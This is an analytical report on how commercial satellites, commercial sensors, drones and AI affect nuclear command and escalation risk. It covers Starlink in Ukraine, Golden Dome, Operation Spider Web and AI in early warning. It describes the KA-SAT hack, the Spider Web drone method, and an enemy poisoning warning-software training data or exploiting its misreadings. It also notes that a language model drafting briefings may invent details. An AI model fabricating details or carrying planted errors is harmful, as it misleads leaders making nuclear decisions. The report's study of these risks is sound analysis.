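### Who operates the satellite

When a company hands a finished satellite to the military, as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman did with the current warning satellites, the military decides who uses it, when it moves and how to respond to an attack. Officials also have a clear opportunity before they sign the contract to ask whether nuclear and conventional forces should share the satellite.

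Ayala Arboleda notes that a company that sells a service from its own satellites keeps much more freedom, and the American procedure for choosing and using such services is still largely undefined. A satellite might become shared without anyone deciding that it should, because the operator took on another military customer.

The Space Development Agency, the part of the US Space Force that buys large constellations of small satellites, combines some features of both. Smith (2026), in *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites*, reports that York Space Systems built a batch that a SpaceX rocket launched in July 2026. After testing, the satellites enter military service, with operations centres in Alabama and North Dakota. The government gets commercial prices, about $14 million per satellite on average, without giving a company the power to switch off the service.

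A company can also alarm other countries by manoeuvring its own spacecraft. Some firms can now approach satellites in geostationary orbit to service them, and a repair craft looks much like a weapon on a collision course. Because everything in that orbit travels in the same direction, an attacker could approach slowly from behind under the pretext of servicing a satellite. Ayala Arboleda reports that private satellites serving military customers make unusual manoeuvres more often than others. He suggests that better tracking could support agreed keep-out zones around the satellites most important to nuclear forces.

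Ayala Arboleda's point that no satellite believed to carry launch orders or give early warning is in low orbit may soon be out of date. *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test* (Albon, 2024) reports that prototype missile-tracking satellites were already collecting data there in 2024. By October 2026 the Space Development Agency had 84 newer relay satellites in low orbit, and 28 tracking satellites are to join them, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. The network should begin providing missile warning and tracking in 2027. The Congressional Research Service puts the Pentagon's 2026 request for missile warning and tracking from space at $3.5 billion, on top of an assumed $9.4 billion from a separate spending law.

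### Viasat and Starlink in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces, among others. The hackers entered the network's management system through a badly configured remote-access device and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. This disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe and cut the remote-control link to about 5,800 German wind turbines, but did not damage the satellite. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

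This resembled an incidental attack. Russia disrupted a communications network to help a conventional invasion, and the damage spread to countries that were not fighting. Nobody took it for the start of a nuclear strike. But KA-SAT had no known nuclear role, so the case supports only the early part of Acton's argument, that a nuclear power will attack a foreign company's space service if its enemy is using it. Later in 2022, a Russian official said that civilian satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets.

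Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet constellation, which has resisted Russian cyberattacks unusually well, though Ayala Arboleda cautions that Russia may be saving some methods for later. Elon Musk's control of the service has been a greater problem than the cyberattacks. He reportedly cut off Ukrainian forces more than once, without consulting the American or Ukrainian military, because he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Musk has said that in the best-known episode, near Crimea, the service was not active and he refused a request to turn it on.

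By either account, a private citizen made a battlefield decision based on his own estimate of nuclear risk. He may have been right to be cautious, but a nuclear force could not depend on a satellite link whose owner might make such a choice in a crisis. An enemy that knew this could aim its threats at the owner.

Ayala Arboleda adds that Musk's quarrel with President Trump further reduced trust between SpaceX and the government. The Space Force still gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract in May 2026.

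### Golden Dome

That contract is part of Golden Dome, the nationwide US missile-defence system that Trump ordered in January 2025. It pays for a constellation that will track aircraft from low orbit and should be operating by 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* (2026). The first launches took place in September 2026, according to the Space Force, as reported in Defense Daily's *SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF*.

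Missile tracking relies on the same industry. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Issues RFI for Tracking Layer Tranche 4 Demos* lists agreements worth about $3.5 billion for 72 tracking satellites in December 2025, and about $1.75 billion for another 36, specifically for Golden Dome, in July 2026. Both come to about $49 million a satellite. SpaceX rockets have launched the Space Development Agency's recent relay satellites, including those made by other companies, so a long grounding of one type of rocket could delay much of the plan.

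Golden Dome may also include interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch. Lockheed Martin has proposed testing one by 2028. Ayala Arboleda cites an analyst who thinks companies could do every job in the system except decide to fire. He doubts the industry understands what is at stake. One executive, asked to imagine an interceptor destroying another country's climate satellite, suggested Washington could say "whoops" and buy a replacement. An interceptor might also hit a rocket carrying harmless cargo into space.

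The plan makes Acton's scenario more plausible in one way. If the same satellites warn of nuclear attack, track conventional missiles and guide interceptors, an enemy has more reasons to attack them early in a conventional war. Russia and China already worry that the United States could destroy most of their nuclear missiles and shoot down the rest, and even a moderately effective system would increase that fear.

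Secrecy may increase the risk. The Space Force acknowledged the first launch of the aircraft-tracking satellites but will not acknowledge each later launch. Hiding a satellite's purpose can protect it, but an enemy that doesn't know which satellites serve nuclear forces can't deliberately avoid attacking them.

### Are large constellations safer?

An enemy could badly damage American nuclear communications by destroying a few AEHF satellites. Hundreds of small satellites would be much harder to destroy, and the owner could replace losses fairly quickly. This weakens Acton's argument, because an attacker gains less from each satellite it hits and the owner has less reason to panic at losing a few. Acton accepts that large constellations survive physical attack better than single satellites.

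There are no current plans to use commercial constellations for nuclear command. Ayala Arboleda thinks Starlink could be a cheap backup because its orbit and software differ from those of the existing system. An enemy would then have to defeat two different networks.

Having many satellites does not protect a constellation against a fault they all share. In July 2025 a software failure at SpaceX, not an attack, interrupted Starlink around the world for about two and a half hours, including at the Ukrainian front. The Viasat hackers likewise reached thousands of users through one management system. A constellation also makes low orbit more crowded, and debris from one collision there can cause others.

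A nuclear explosion in low orbit is a more drastic threat. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that the added radiation could make most satellites there fail, some within weeks. The United States suspects that Russia is developing such a weapon. An attack would also wreck the satellites of Russia's friends and probably its own, so it would rarely make sense. But if ordinary weapons can't disable a constellation, a desperate government might find a nuclear one more tempting. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that the think tank wanted better radiation protection for low-orbit satellites that support nuclear command, though nobody is certain how well shielding would work.

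For these reasons, Ayala Arboleda is neutral on private companies. They can make nuclear communications harder to destroy, but they can also introduce an unreliable owner or a new reason to attack. He wants companies to take part in military exercises and governments to agree on which jobs are appropriate for private firms.

### Separating nuclear and conventional communications

The United States has decided to split the work of the AEHF satellites between two systems. Evolved Strategic SATCOM will carry messages for national leaders and nuclear forces, while Protected Tactical SATCOM will serve conventional forces at nearly twenty times the data rate. In 2023, Wilson and Rumbaugh expected the nuclear system to begin operating in 2031.

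Wilson and Rumbaugh found that the decision had little to do with preventing nuclear war. Pentagon leaders considered separation repeatedly from 2010 to 2016 and rejected it each time, although one study recommended it despite a projected 18 percent increase in lifetime costs. Congress then gave the armed services more control over purchases and created a faster purchasing process with less oversight. The Air Force used this freedom to divide the programme step by step between 2017 and 2019, and Wilson and Rumbaugh found no formal approval from the Pentagon's central leadership. This fits Acton's complaint that officials gave escalation little weight when buying satellites, although he might welcome the result in this case.

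Separation may make attacks on the non-nuclear satellites more likely, because an enemy may hesitate to attack a satellite that also carries nuclear orders. General John Hyten, who supported separation, acknowledged this in 2016 but thought that protecting the nuclear satellites was worth that risk.

The risk is roughly the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that it leads to nuclear use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy in a conventional war has a 10 percent chance of attacking a shared satellite, and that such an attack has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. The risk is then 0.5 percent. If putting nuclear and other users on separate satellites cuts the chance of nuclear escalation to 1 percent but raises the chance of attack to 40 percent, the risk falls to 0.4 percent. If the chance of attack rises to 60 percent instead, the risk rises to 0.6 percent.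 With these numbers, separation reduces the risk only if it makes attacks less than five times as likely.

The enemy must also be able to tell the satellites apart. Hitting a purely nuclear one by mistake could be worse than hitting a shared one, because Washington would have no innocent explanation for the attack. *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* (Cleobury and Mennesson, 2025) proposes that the major powers promise not to target nuclear command satellites. Such a promise would be easier to keep if each country identified the satellites it meant, and more credible if those satellites did not also serve conventional forces. The warning satellites would still serve both, because the split covers only communications.

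### The case against the entanglement argument

In their 2021 brief for the Atlantic Council, Kroenig and Massa mainly argue against "use it or lose it", the claim that a government afraid of losing its nuclear weapons will fire them first. They point out that it could also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, or send submarines to sea and hide its mobile missiles. Firing first at a country able to retaliate would bring about the disaster the government feared.

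They also cite three past conflicts. Soviet pilots fought American B-29s in the Korean War, although this type of bomber had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. In 1999 India bombed Pakistani positions with Mirage 2000 aircraft, which were part of its nuclear force. In 1991 an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

These cases show that leaders don't automatically assume the worst when an enemy uses a dual-capable aircraft. But none of them involved an attack on satellites, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that they have no comparable case of a blinding attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system.

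A closer case came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. The attack worried American officials, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This somewhat supports the sceptics, but it was a much weaker test than the same damage from an American missile would have been, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow had no reason to fear a nuclear strike from it.

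The reply to "use it or lose it" also misses part of Acton's argument. In his satellite scenario, the United States is the victim and has plenty of weapons that would survive a first strike. He expects it to take steps short of nuclear use, such as threats or deeper conventional attacks, which then frighten the other side. Kroenig and Massa have a stronger objection, which is that writers on entanglement rarely explain how such steps lead to a decision to launch. They accept that putting forces on alert, or letting junior commanders decide whether to launch, could make an accident more likely, and that this deserves more study.

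They add that sharing may keep the peace, because an enemy that fears escalation will leave shared systems alone. Hyten was willing to give up this deterrent effect. It protects satellites only if attackers take the danger of escalation seriously, and Acton and colleagues found little sign of that in Moscow or Beijing.

### What evidence would decide the question

The two sides predict different reactions from leaders who lose a shared satellite, and researchers could test some of these predictions in a war game with serving officers and officials. Half the teams would lose a satellite that serves only conventional forces and half would lose a shared one, with everything else the same. If the teams that lost the shared satellite were no more likely to expect a nuclear attack, that would be evidence against Acton's argument. If they did expect one but chose to wait, that would support the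 sceptics' view that leaders would show restraint. Players know that nobody will die, so the results would be better evidence of how people interpret an attack than of how they would respond to it.

Governments have better evidence in their files. Warning satellites sometimes fail or suffer interference, and records of these incidents should show what officers first thought had happened, especially during a crisis. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese war plans could show whether the two countries plan to attack shared satellites or to spare them for fear of a nuclear response. Acton and colleagues urged each country to study the risks and benefits of sharing for itself, probably in secret.

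Once the United States stops sending nuclear messages through its conventional communications satellites, analysts will also be able to compare how often those satellites are jammed or closely approached before and after the change, without needing secret files. If these incidents increase, sharing was probably protecting the satellites, and if they stay at the same level, separation did less harm than its critics feared. Analysts would have to allow for changes in the weapons and in relations between the countries, and they can't begin until both the nuclear and conventional systems are in orbit.

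## Commercial sensors, data and drones that expose nuclear forces

Companies now sell satellite images as good as those only governments once had, and phones and apps record a great deal about where people go. AI can search this data much faster than human analysts can. Cheap drones also give an attacker a new way to reach a target. A nuclear force that an enemy can find and reach may not survive a first strike, even if its own satellites keep working.

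### How nuclear forces survive

Nuclear forces survive by hiding, moving, hardening and dispersing. A missile submarine hides in the ocean. A truck-mounted launcher moves, so an enemy's information about its position soon goes out of date. A silo's thick concrete protects its missile from all but a very close explosion. Bombers disperse among several airfields so that one attack can't destroy them all.

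Commercial imagery has exposed fixed sites and parked aircraft the most. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, use it to study Russian silos, submarine bases and warhead stores. They compared images of airfields and repair plants through 2025 and estimated that Russia has about 60 active heavy bombers. Moscow and Washington have photographed each other's silos from space since the 1960s, but now a country without spy satellites, or a few researchers at a think tank, can do much the same.

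Images show launchers but seldom show how many warheads they carry. Kristensen and colleagues expect their estimates to become less reliable because Russia has not shared the data required by the New START treaty since September 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Documents posted online can also expose nuclear forces. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) describes how Russian contractors kept uploading documents to a public procurement website as late as September 2024, including blueprints of missile silos and bunkers. Danish and German journalists collected two million of these documents. Knowing a silo's layout doesn't give an attacker the means to destroy the missile inside, and a small drone can't break the silo open. Some of the people interviewed by Shaw and colleagues fear that more accurate conventional missiles could eventually do so.

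### Operation Spider Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones after eighteen months of preparation. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. TRT World's *Over 40 Russian strategic bomber jets hit in ‘large-scale' Ukrainian attack* reports that the SBU took the drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Trucks carried the cabins close to the bases, and the SBU opened the roofs by remote control. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports that the operators used Russia's own mobile phone network to launch the drones.

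Accounts differ on how much the drones did by themselves. *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the American think tank CSIS, says the drones found and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) that human operators had reportedly chosen the targets. Both accounts could be true if software took over for the last part of a flight.

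The damage figures differ even more. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage, and it repeated those figures a year later (*Anniversary of the "Spider's Web" special operation*). American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counted 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 affected aircraft in the drones' footage. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them.

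Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. An aircraft hit by a drone may still be repairable, and some totals include transport and radar planes. For nuclear risk, the important figure is the number of nuclear-capable bombers disabled. Wan puts it at 10 to 13, but his source is an article that the Russian site Pravda.ru published the day after the attack. Liang's later count of 11 supports that range. It consists of seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers and four Tu-22M3s, a shorter-range type that can also carry nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues also count seven Tu-95s destroyed, and mention an eighth reportedly damaged.

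The bombers were easy targets because they were concentrated at a few bases and parked close together in the open. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have runways long enough for heavy bombers, and that only four could house them permanently. After repeated Ukrainian attacks on Engels, one of the two main bases, commanders moved some aircraft to Belaya and to Olenya in the Arctic. The drones later did most of their damage at those two bases. New START allowed hangars, but Russia had built none, partly because its planners assumed that fear of a nuclear response would protect the bombers. A few days before the attack, the defence minister had inspected a model of a fabric shelter.

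A Russian commentator suggested that the newly published silo documents had helped Ukraine find the bombers, but this is unlikely because the articles appeared only four days before the attack. Podvig thought that "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the aircraft were there. Ukraine already knew where the bombers were and needed a way to reach them, so Spider Web is much better evidence about cheap drones than about new sensors.

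Commercial images have since shown how Russia reacted. Kristensen and colleagues find the Tu-160s, Russia's other heavy bombers, scattered among several bases. Most of the Tu-95s are now at Ukrainka, in the far east, where they are farther from Ukraine but more concentrated. Russia has also put up anti-drone nets at a submarine base on its Pacific coast, where a docked submarine is about as easy to find as a parked bomber.

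The attack protected Ukraine's cities less than its scale suggested. The Insider estimates that Russia lost about a fifth of its combat-ready Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers, yet its missile and drone launches rose from an average of about 90 a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

Russia's defence ministry called the strikes "terrorist attacks" and said its forces had repelled them, but admitted that several aircraft had caught fire. Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to help prevent further escalation, and a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the West of supporting the attack. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would have to respond.

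Russian military bloggers were angrier, and one called the attack Russia's Pearl Harbor. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* reports that another popular channel, Dva Majora, called for nuclear strikes on Ukraine, warning that otherwise any country might think it could attack Russia's bombers without consequence. Meduza (2025) quoted Oleg Tsaryov, a former separatist leader, who expected no great retaliation because there had been none after heavy losses in Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia's response was closer to what Tsaryov expected. It launched large drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, but they were similar to earlier ones, and its negotiators still met Ukraine's in Istanbul.

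Experts disagree about whether Russia's doctrine would have allowed a nuclear response to Spider Web. The 2024 version lists an attack on important military infrastructure as a possible reason for nuclear use, if losing that infrastructure would disrupt a nuclear response. CSIS thinks Spider Web met that condition. Podvig thinks it did not, because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. His reading fits the numbers better, since Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases. The attack did not damage the missiles that carry the rest.

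Starchak's further explanation is that Russia had used these bombers for years to fire conventional missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine, so in practice they had become conventional weapons and a normal target. CSIS notes that the Kremlin had also reacted mildly to earlier attacks on nuclear-capable aircraft when Ukraine used its own drones, and more sharply when it saw Western help. These explanations are compatible, but the Kremlin's deliberations are secret, so outsiders cannot say which mattered most.

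Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council takes Spider Web as evidence that analysts exaggerate the danger of conventional attacks on nuclear forces. It does count against the idea that any such attack automatically leads to nuclear war. That evidence has since grown, as RUSI's *Ukraine is quietly destroying Russia’s irreplaceable bombers* (2026) reports that Ukraine was still destroying Tu-95s in September 2026. But Massa makes an exception for attacks that threaten a large part of an arsenal, and Spider Web threatened far less than that.

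In *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, Gough (2025) worries that Ukraine could draw too broad a lesson from its successful attack on Russian aircraft. Missile silos and submarines are central to Russia's ability to retaliate, so the Kremlin might react very differently to an attack on them. He also worries that inflated damage reports could push leaders towards escalation after a more serious attack. In this case, Western media repeated an unverified claim that more than 40 aircraft had been hit, but Russian officials played down their losses, which probably made restraint easier.

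Defending bombers against such an attack is possible but difficult. The US Army and Marine Corps bought 690 Coyote interceptors in 2025 at $130,000 each, while Ukraine's drones reportedly cost a few thousand dollars each at most. An interceptor is still far cheaper than a bomber, which makes this price gap less important. CSIS considers it harder to decide who may shoot down a drone inside the United States, where several civilian and military agencies share responsibility and would need new legal powers.

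### Data about the people who run nuclear forces

Nuclear force personnel also leave more traces than they once did. Shaw and colleagues describe a weather officer the US Air Force sent to a remote Montana station in 1969. He hunted for his meat and ordered from a catalogue once a year, so a foreign spy would have had trouble learning anything about him. His successors carry phones, shop online and depend on commercial networks, and even the careful ones can be recorded by other people's cameras and microphones.

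This is why interviewees in the NTI study worried so much about personnel. Armed forces screen nuclear personnel for poor judgement, doubtful loyalty and vulnerability to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues argue that screening works less well if an enemy can study people who have already passed and look for ways to create new weaknesses in them.

After a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023, Russia said their phones had given away their position, although blaming the soldiers also suited their commanders. Nobody has publicly documented a similar attack on nuclear personnel. One interviewee imagined "digital decimation", in which years of preparation let an enemy suddenly reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more. That loss would not disarm a large force, but it could be serious if it fell on a small team whose work nobody else could do.

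The interviewees also suggested defences. Shirley Ann Jackson, a former university president, proposed adding invented personnel to commercial databases, so that any approach to them would warn of an attack on real personnel. Another interviewee thought governments might ask some companies to handle data differently, permanently or during a crisis.

### How many launchers would survive?

A calculation shows how good an attacker's information has to be. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has the same probability, *p*, of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

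| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who destroys nine in ten of a defender's 100 launchers still faces about ten missiles, each of which may carry several warheads. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. Most of the danger to the defender therefore comes from the last few percentage points of improvement in the attacker's success rate, which are probably the hardest to gain.

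The assumption that attacks on different launchers succeed or fail independently is weak, because the same satellites, software and communications would guide them all. A single failure could save many launchers together, for example if a sensor broke down or the software mistook a decoy for the real thing every time. If the 0.99 case included a 5 percent chance of such a failure leaving half the launchers untouched, the attacker would have a 5 percent chance of facing at least 50 surviving launchers. With independent results, the chance of facing even ten would be less than one in ten million.

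Something like this apparently happened during Spider Web. Podvig mentions reports that a truck carrying drones caught fire on its way to the Ukrainka base. If the reports are right, that accident spared all the bombers there.

Shared failures can also hurt the defender. An enemy that obtained the patrol plan for all 100 launchers might destroy them all at once. If there is a 90 percent chance that the enemy has the plan and destroys every launcher, and a 10 percent chance that it lacks the plan and destroys none, the average number of survivors is still ten. But the chance that none survives is 90 percent, compared with 0.003 percent if each launcher independently had a 90 percent chance of being destroyed. A defender should therefore avoid relying on one hiding method or one set of codes.

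Neither side can measure these shared risks well. An attacker can test a satellite or a missile but can't rehearse the whole attack against an enemy trying to escape, and that uncertainty is a good reason not to attack.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

Whether *p* is rising for mobile launchers depends largely on how quickly information reaches a weapon. Half an hour after a satellite photographs it, a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so faster analysis could help an attacker a great deal. Roads limit where a real launcher can go, but forests, tunnels and clouds help to hide it.

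In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says an American planner whose information is slightly out of date might assign two or three nuclear weapons to one launcher in a forest. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could strike sooner, and Vaddi thinks this might eventually let the United States manage with fewer nuclear weapons. The launcher's owner would probably see the circling weapon as a threat to its ability to retaliate. Spider Web does not show that such a weapon would work, because its targets were parked at known airfields.

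Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so navies mainly listen for them, and the ocean is noisy. AI could help by picking out faint sounds or by combining weak clues from many sensors. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who took part in the same discussion, is "profoundly worried" about this. He doubts that such large vessels can stay hidden, and says the United States can't count on it even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but he believes even a 10 percent increase in risk could change how Washington deploys its forces. He expects navies to use AI to hide submarines as well as to find them.

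Neither man supports his forecast with a sea trial or a measurement. Navies keep their best results secret, so public evidence can't settle the argument. McGuire is right that a submarine ordered today has to stay hidden for decades. He would still build the new American submarines, while planning for the possibility that they become easier to find. Countries are unlikely to agree not to hunt one another's submarines because, as Vaddi points out, the United States would want to find enemy submarines in a nuclear war.

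### Detection against deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, expects AI to help those who hide more than those who search, according to Shaw and colleagues' summary of his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He expects it to be easier to feed false data into an enemy's systems than to detect it, and he thinks Russia is already buying weapons with that in mind.

Decoys are one reason he could be right even if sensors become excellent. Suppose the country with 100 launchers also puts out 300 convincing copies. The attacker finds all 400 objects but can't tell which are real, and has 200 weapons, each certain to destroy its target. On average, the attack destroys 50 real launchers and leaves 50. To be sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need 400 weapons or a way to recognise the copies.

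A decoy has to work against the sensor the enemy uses. NZCity reports that Russia had painted the outlines of aircraft on the tarmac at its air bases, apparently as decoys for satellites. Paint might mislead someone viewing a poor satellite image, but it is unlikely to work against an approaching drone with a camera. Convincing copies would have to match the heat, radar reflections and movement of real launchers, which makes them more expensive. Using several kinds of sensor together can therefore reduce the advantage that Geist expects.

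Deception can also undermine deterrence, because hidden launchers deter an attack only if the enemy believes they exist. If false data persuaded a government that it had found all of its rival's missiles, it might strike first in a crisis and discover its mistake only when the rival retaliated with the missiles it had missed.

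## AI in early warning and nuclear decision support

Governments use much the same kinds of sensors and software to judge whether they are under nuclear attack as they do to find a rival's missiles, and false data can mislead them just as badly in both tasks. Several teams handle the information before it reaches a leader. AI could help each team, but it could also introduce an error that later teams miss.

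The term "AI" covers very different kinds of software. Rule-based software follows rules that engineers have written, so the same input always gives the same output. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples. Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce new text or images. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred predictable software whose reasoning they can check.

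Specialists seem to disagree about whether nuclear command systems already use AI, but they appear to mean different things by the term. Shanahan, who was probably thinking of newer kinds of AI, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February workshop of 30 officials and specialists, who broadly agreed that AI, by which they meant mainly rule-based software, was already part of early warning and signal processing.

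### From the sensor to the leader

The first step in early warning is to detect a launch. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that American warning satellites have used software since the 1970s to tell a missile's heat from the background. Machine learning might do this better by comparing a new signal with records of earlier launches. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Such software could fail when a new missile or a harmless event looks unlike any of the examples it was trained on.

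Warning systems then have to combine data from many sensors into one picture, a process known as fusion. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, uses a program called Pathfinder to fuse data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, supported adding "non-traditional sensors" to the missile-warning system. Hays points out that newer satellites often lack the strict nuclear certification of the older ones, so it is unclear how much weight to give their data. Fused data can also look better confirmed than they are. If two feeds draw on the same faulty satellite, a program that treats them as separate will count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

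Officers must next judge whether the tracks mean an attack. In the American system, they do this in a series of conferences that bring in more senior people as the evidence grows. Software can calculate where a missile will land because physics governs its path. Intentions are much harder to predict, as SIPRI points out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), and past crises may be a poor guide to the current one. AI may soon do more at this stage. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss, though some of those connections will be coincidences.

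Someone must then turn the assessment into a briefing that a leader can absorb in minutes. A language model could draft one almost immediately, but it might invent a detail or leave out the caveats in an uncertain report. The workshop participants could not tell whether the United States was considering generative AI for its nuclear forces.

The president would choose from prepared strike plans, which Strategic Command can adapt to the crisis. AI could simulate how an enemy might respond to each plan, or suggest options that the planners had missed. No public evidence shows that the United States uses AI for this. The simulations would depend on guesses about the enemy, and the president might never hear of an option that the software ranked low.

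If the president ordered a launch, staff would send a short coded message by several routes at once, and crews would check it before acting. AI could detect a cyberattack on these links or steer messages around jamming. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents to defend military networks in this way. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the exchange. He also notes that the electronic locks on American warheads deliberately slow the process to allow a last human check. Software designed for speed would work against that check.

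### Training software for an attack that has never happened

Machine-learning software needs examples to learn from, and nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Test launches show what a single missile looks like, usually in peacetime and often after a public warning to ships and aircraft, but not what hundreds look like rising together while an enemy jams the sensors.

Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, which are artificial examples from a simulation. The software then learns the assumptions built into the simulation. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, for example, the software may do badly at recognising an attack with three. Testing it on more data from the same simulation won't reveal the problem, because those data contain the same assumption. The workshop participants thought AI was most useful where real data and clear measures of success were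 available, which favours maintenance over war planning.

Simulated data have already caused one serious false alarm. In November 1979, data from a training tape appeared on NORAD's screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers called a threat assessment conference but went no further, because the warning sensors had detected nothing.

An enemy could also corrupt the training data years in advance, or learn which signals the software misreads and produce them during a crisis. Wan reports that cyber operations during the war in Ukraine have set off false missile alarms. Hiding a real launch would be worse for the defender but probably harder, since several kinds of sensor would have to miss it.

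### The 1983 false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the heat of missile engines. Relations between the two countries were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

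Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. None of these reasons came from the satellite data. Machine-learning software that had not been trained on this kind of reflection might well have mistaken it for a launch too, perhaps with high confidence.

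SIPRI cites the Petrov case as evidence that human judgement has helped to prevent disaster. The case is good evidence that a person can catch an error by drawing on knowledge from outside the system, but it does not show how often people would get such decisions right. Every alarm of this kind so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all would have been right each time. Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from certain. A real attack might also have begun with only a few missiles, aimed at Soviet leaders to prevent them from ordering retaliation.

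### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Petrov's doubts were reasonable partly because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system judges 10,000 ambiguous events a year. It detects 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of harmless events, which gives about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of true alarms is 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099 a year. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore:

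0.00099 / (0.00099 + 1) ≈ 0.1 percent

Cutting false alarms tenfold, to one a decade, raises the chance that an alarm is real only to about 1 percent. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 10 million. To confirm that rate from experience with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need to see the system judge about 30 million harmless events without a mistake, which would take 3,000 years at 10,000 events a year.

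The alarm is still useful. In this example, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 365,000 on an ordinary day and about 1 in 1,000 after an alarm, which is high enough to justify checking the other sensors but far too low to justify a launch.

In a crisis, the same alarm implies a different probability of attack. If leaders believe the chance of an attack that day is 1 percent, the alarm should raise their estimate to 78 percent. If the chance that day is really 1 in 10,000, the correct figure after the alarm is about 3.5 percent. The sensor data are identical in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from a political judgement about how likely an attack was beforehand. Anyone who can frighten the leaders, for instance with a forged video, can therefore make a false alarm more believable without tampering with the warning system.

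### Would several models be safer than one?

Having several AI models vote on a warning, as the NTI study suggests, works very well if their errors are independent. Two models that each err 1 percent of the time would then err together only 0.01 percent of the time. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, they err together 0.5 percent of the time, fifty times as often.

Models are likely to share errors if they learned from the same few test launches or the same simulation, or if their suppliers built them on the same underlying model. Models that analyze the same image may also share errors. Several programs analyzing the sunlit clouds that triggered the 1983 Soviet false alarm might all have reported missiles.

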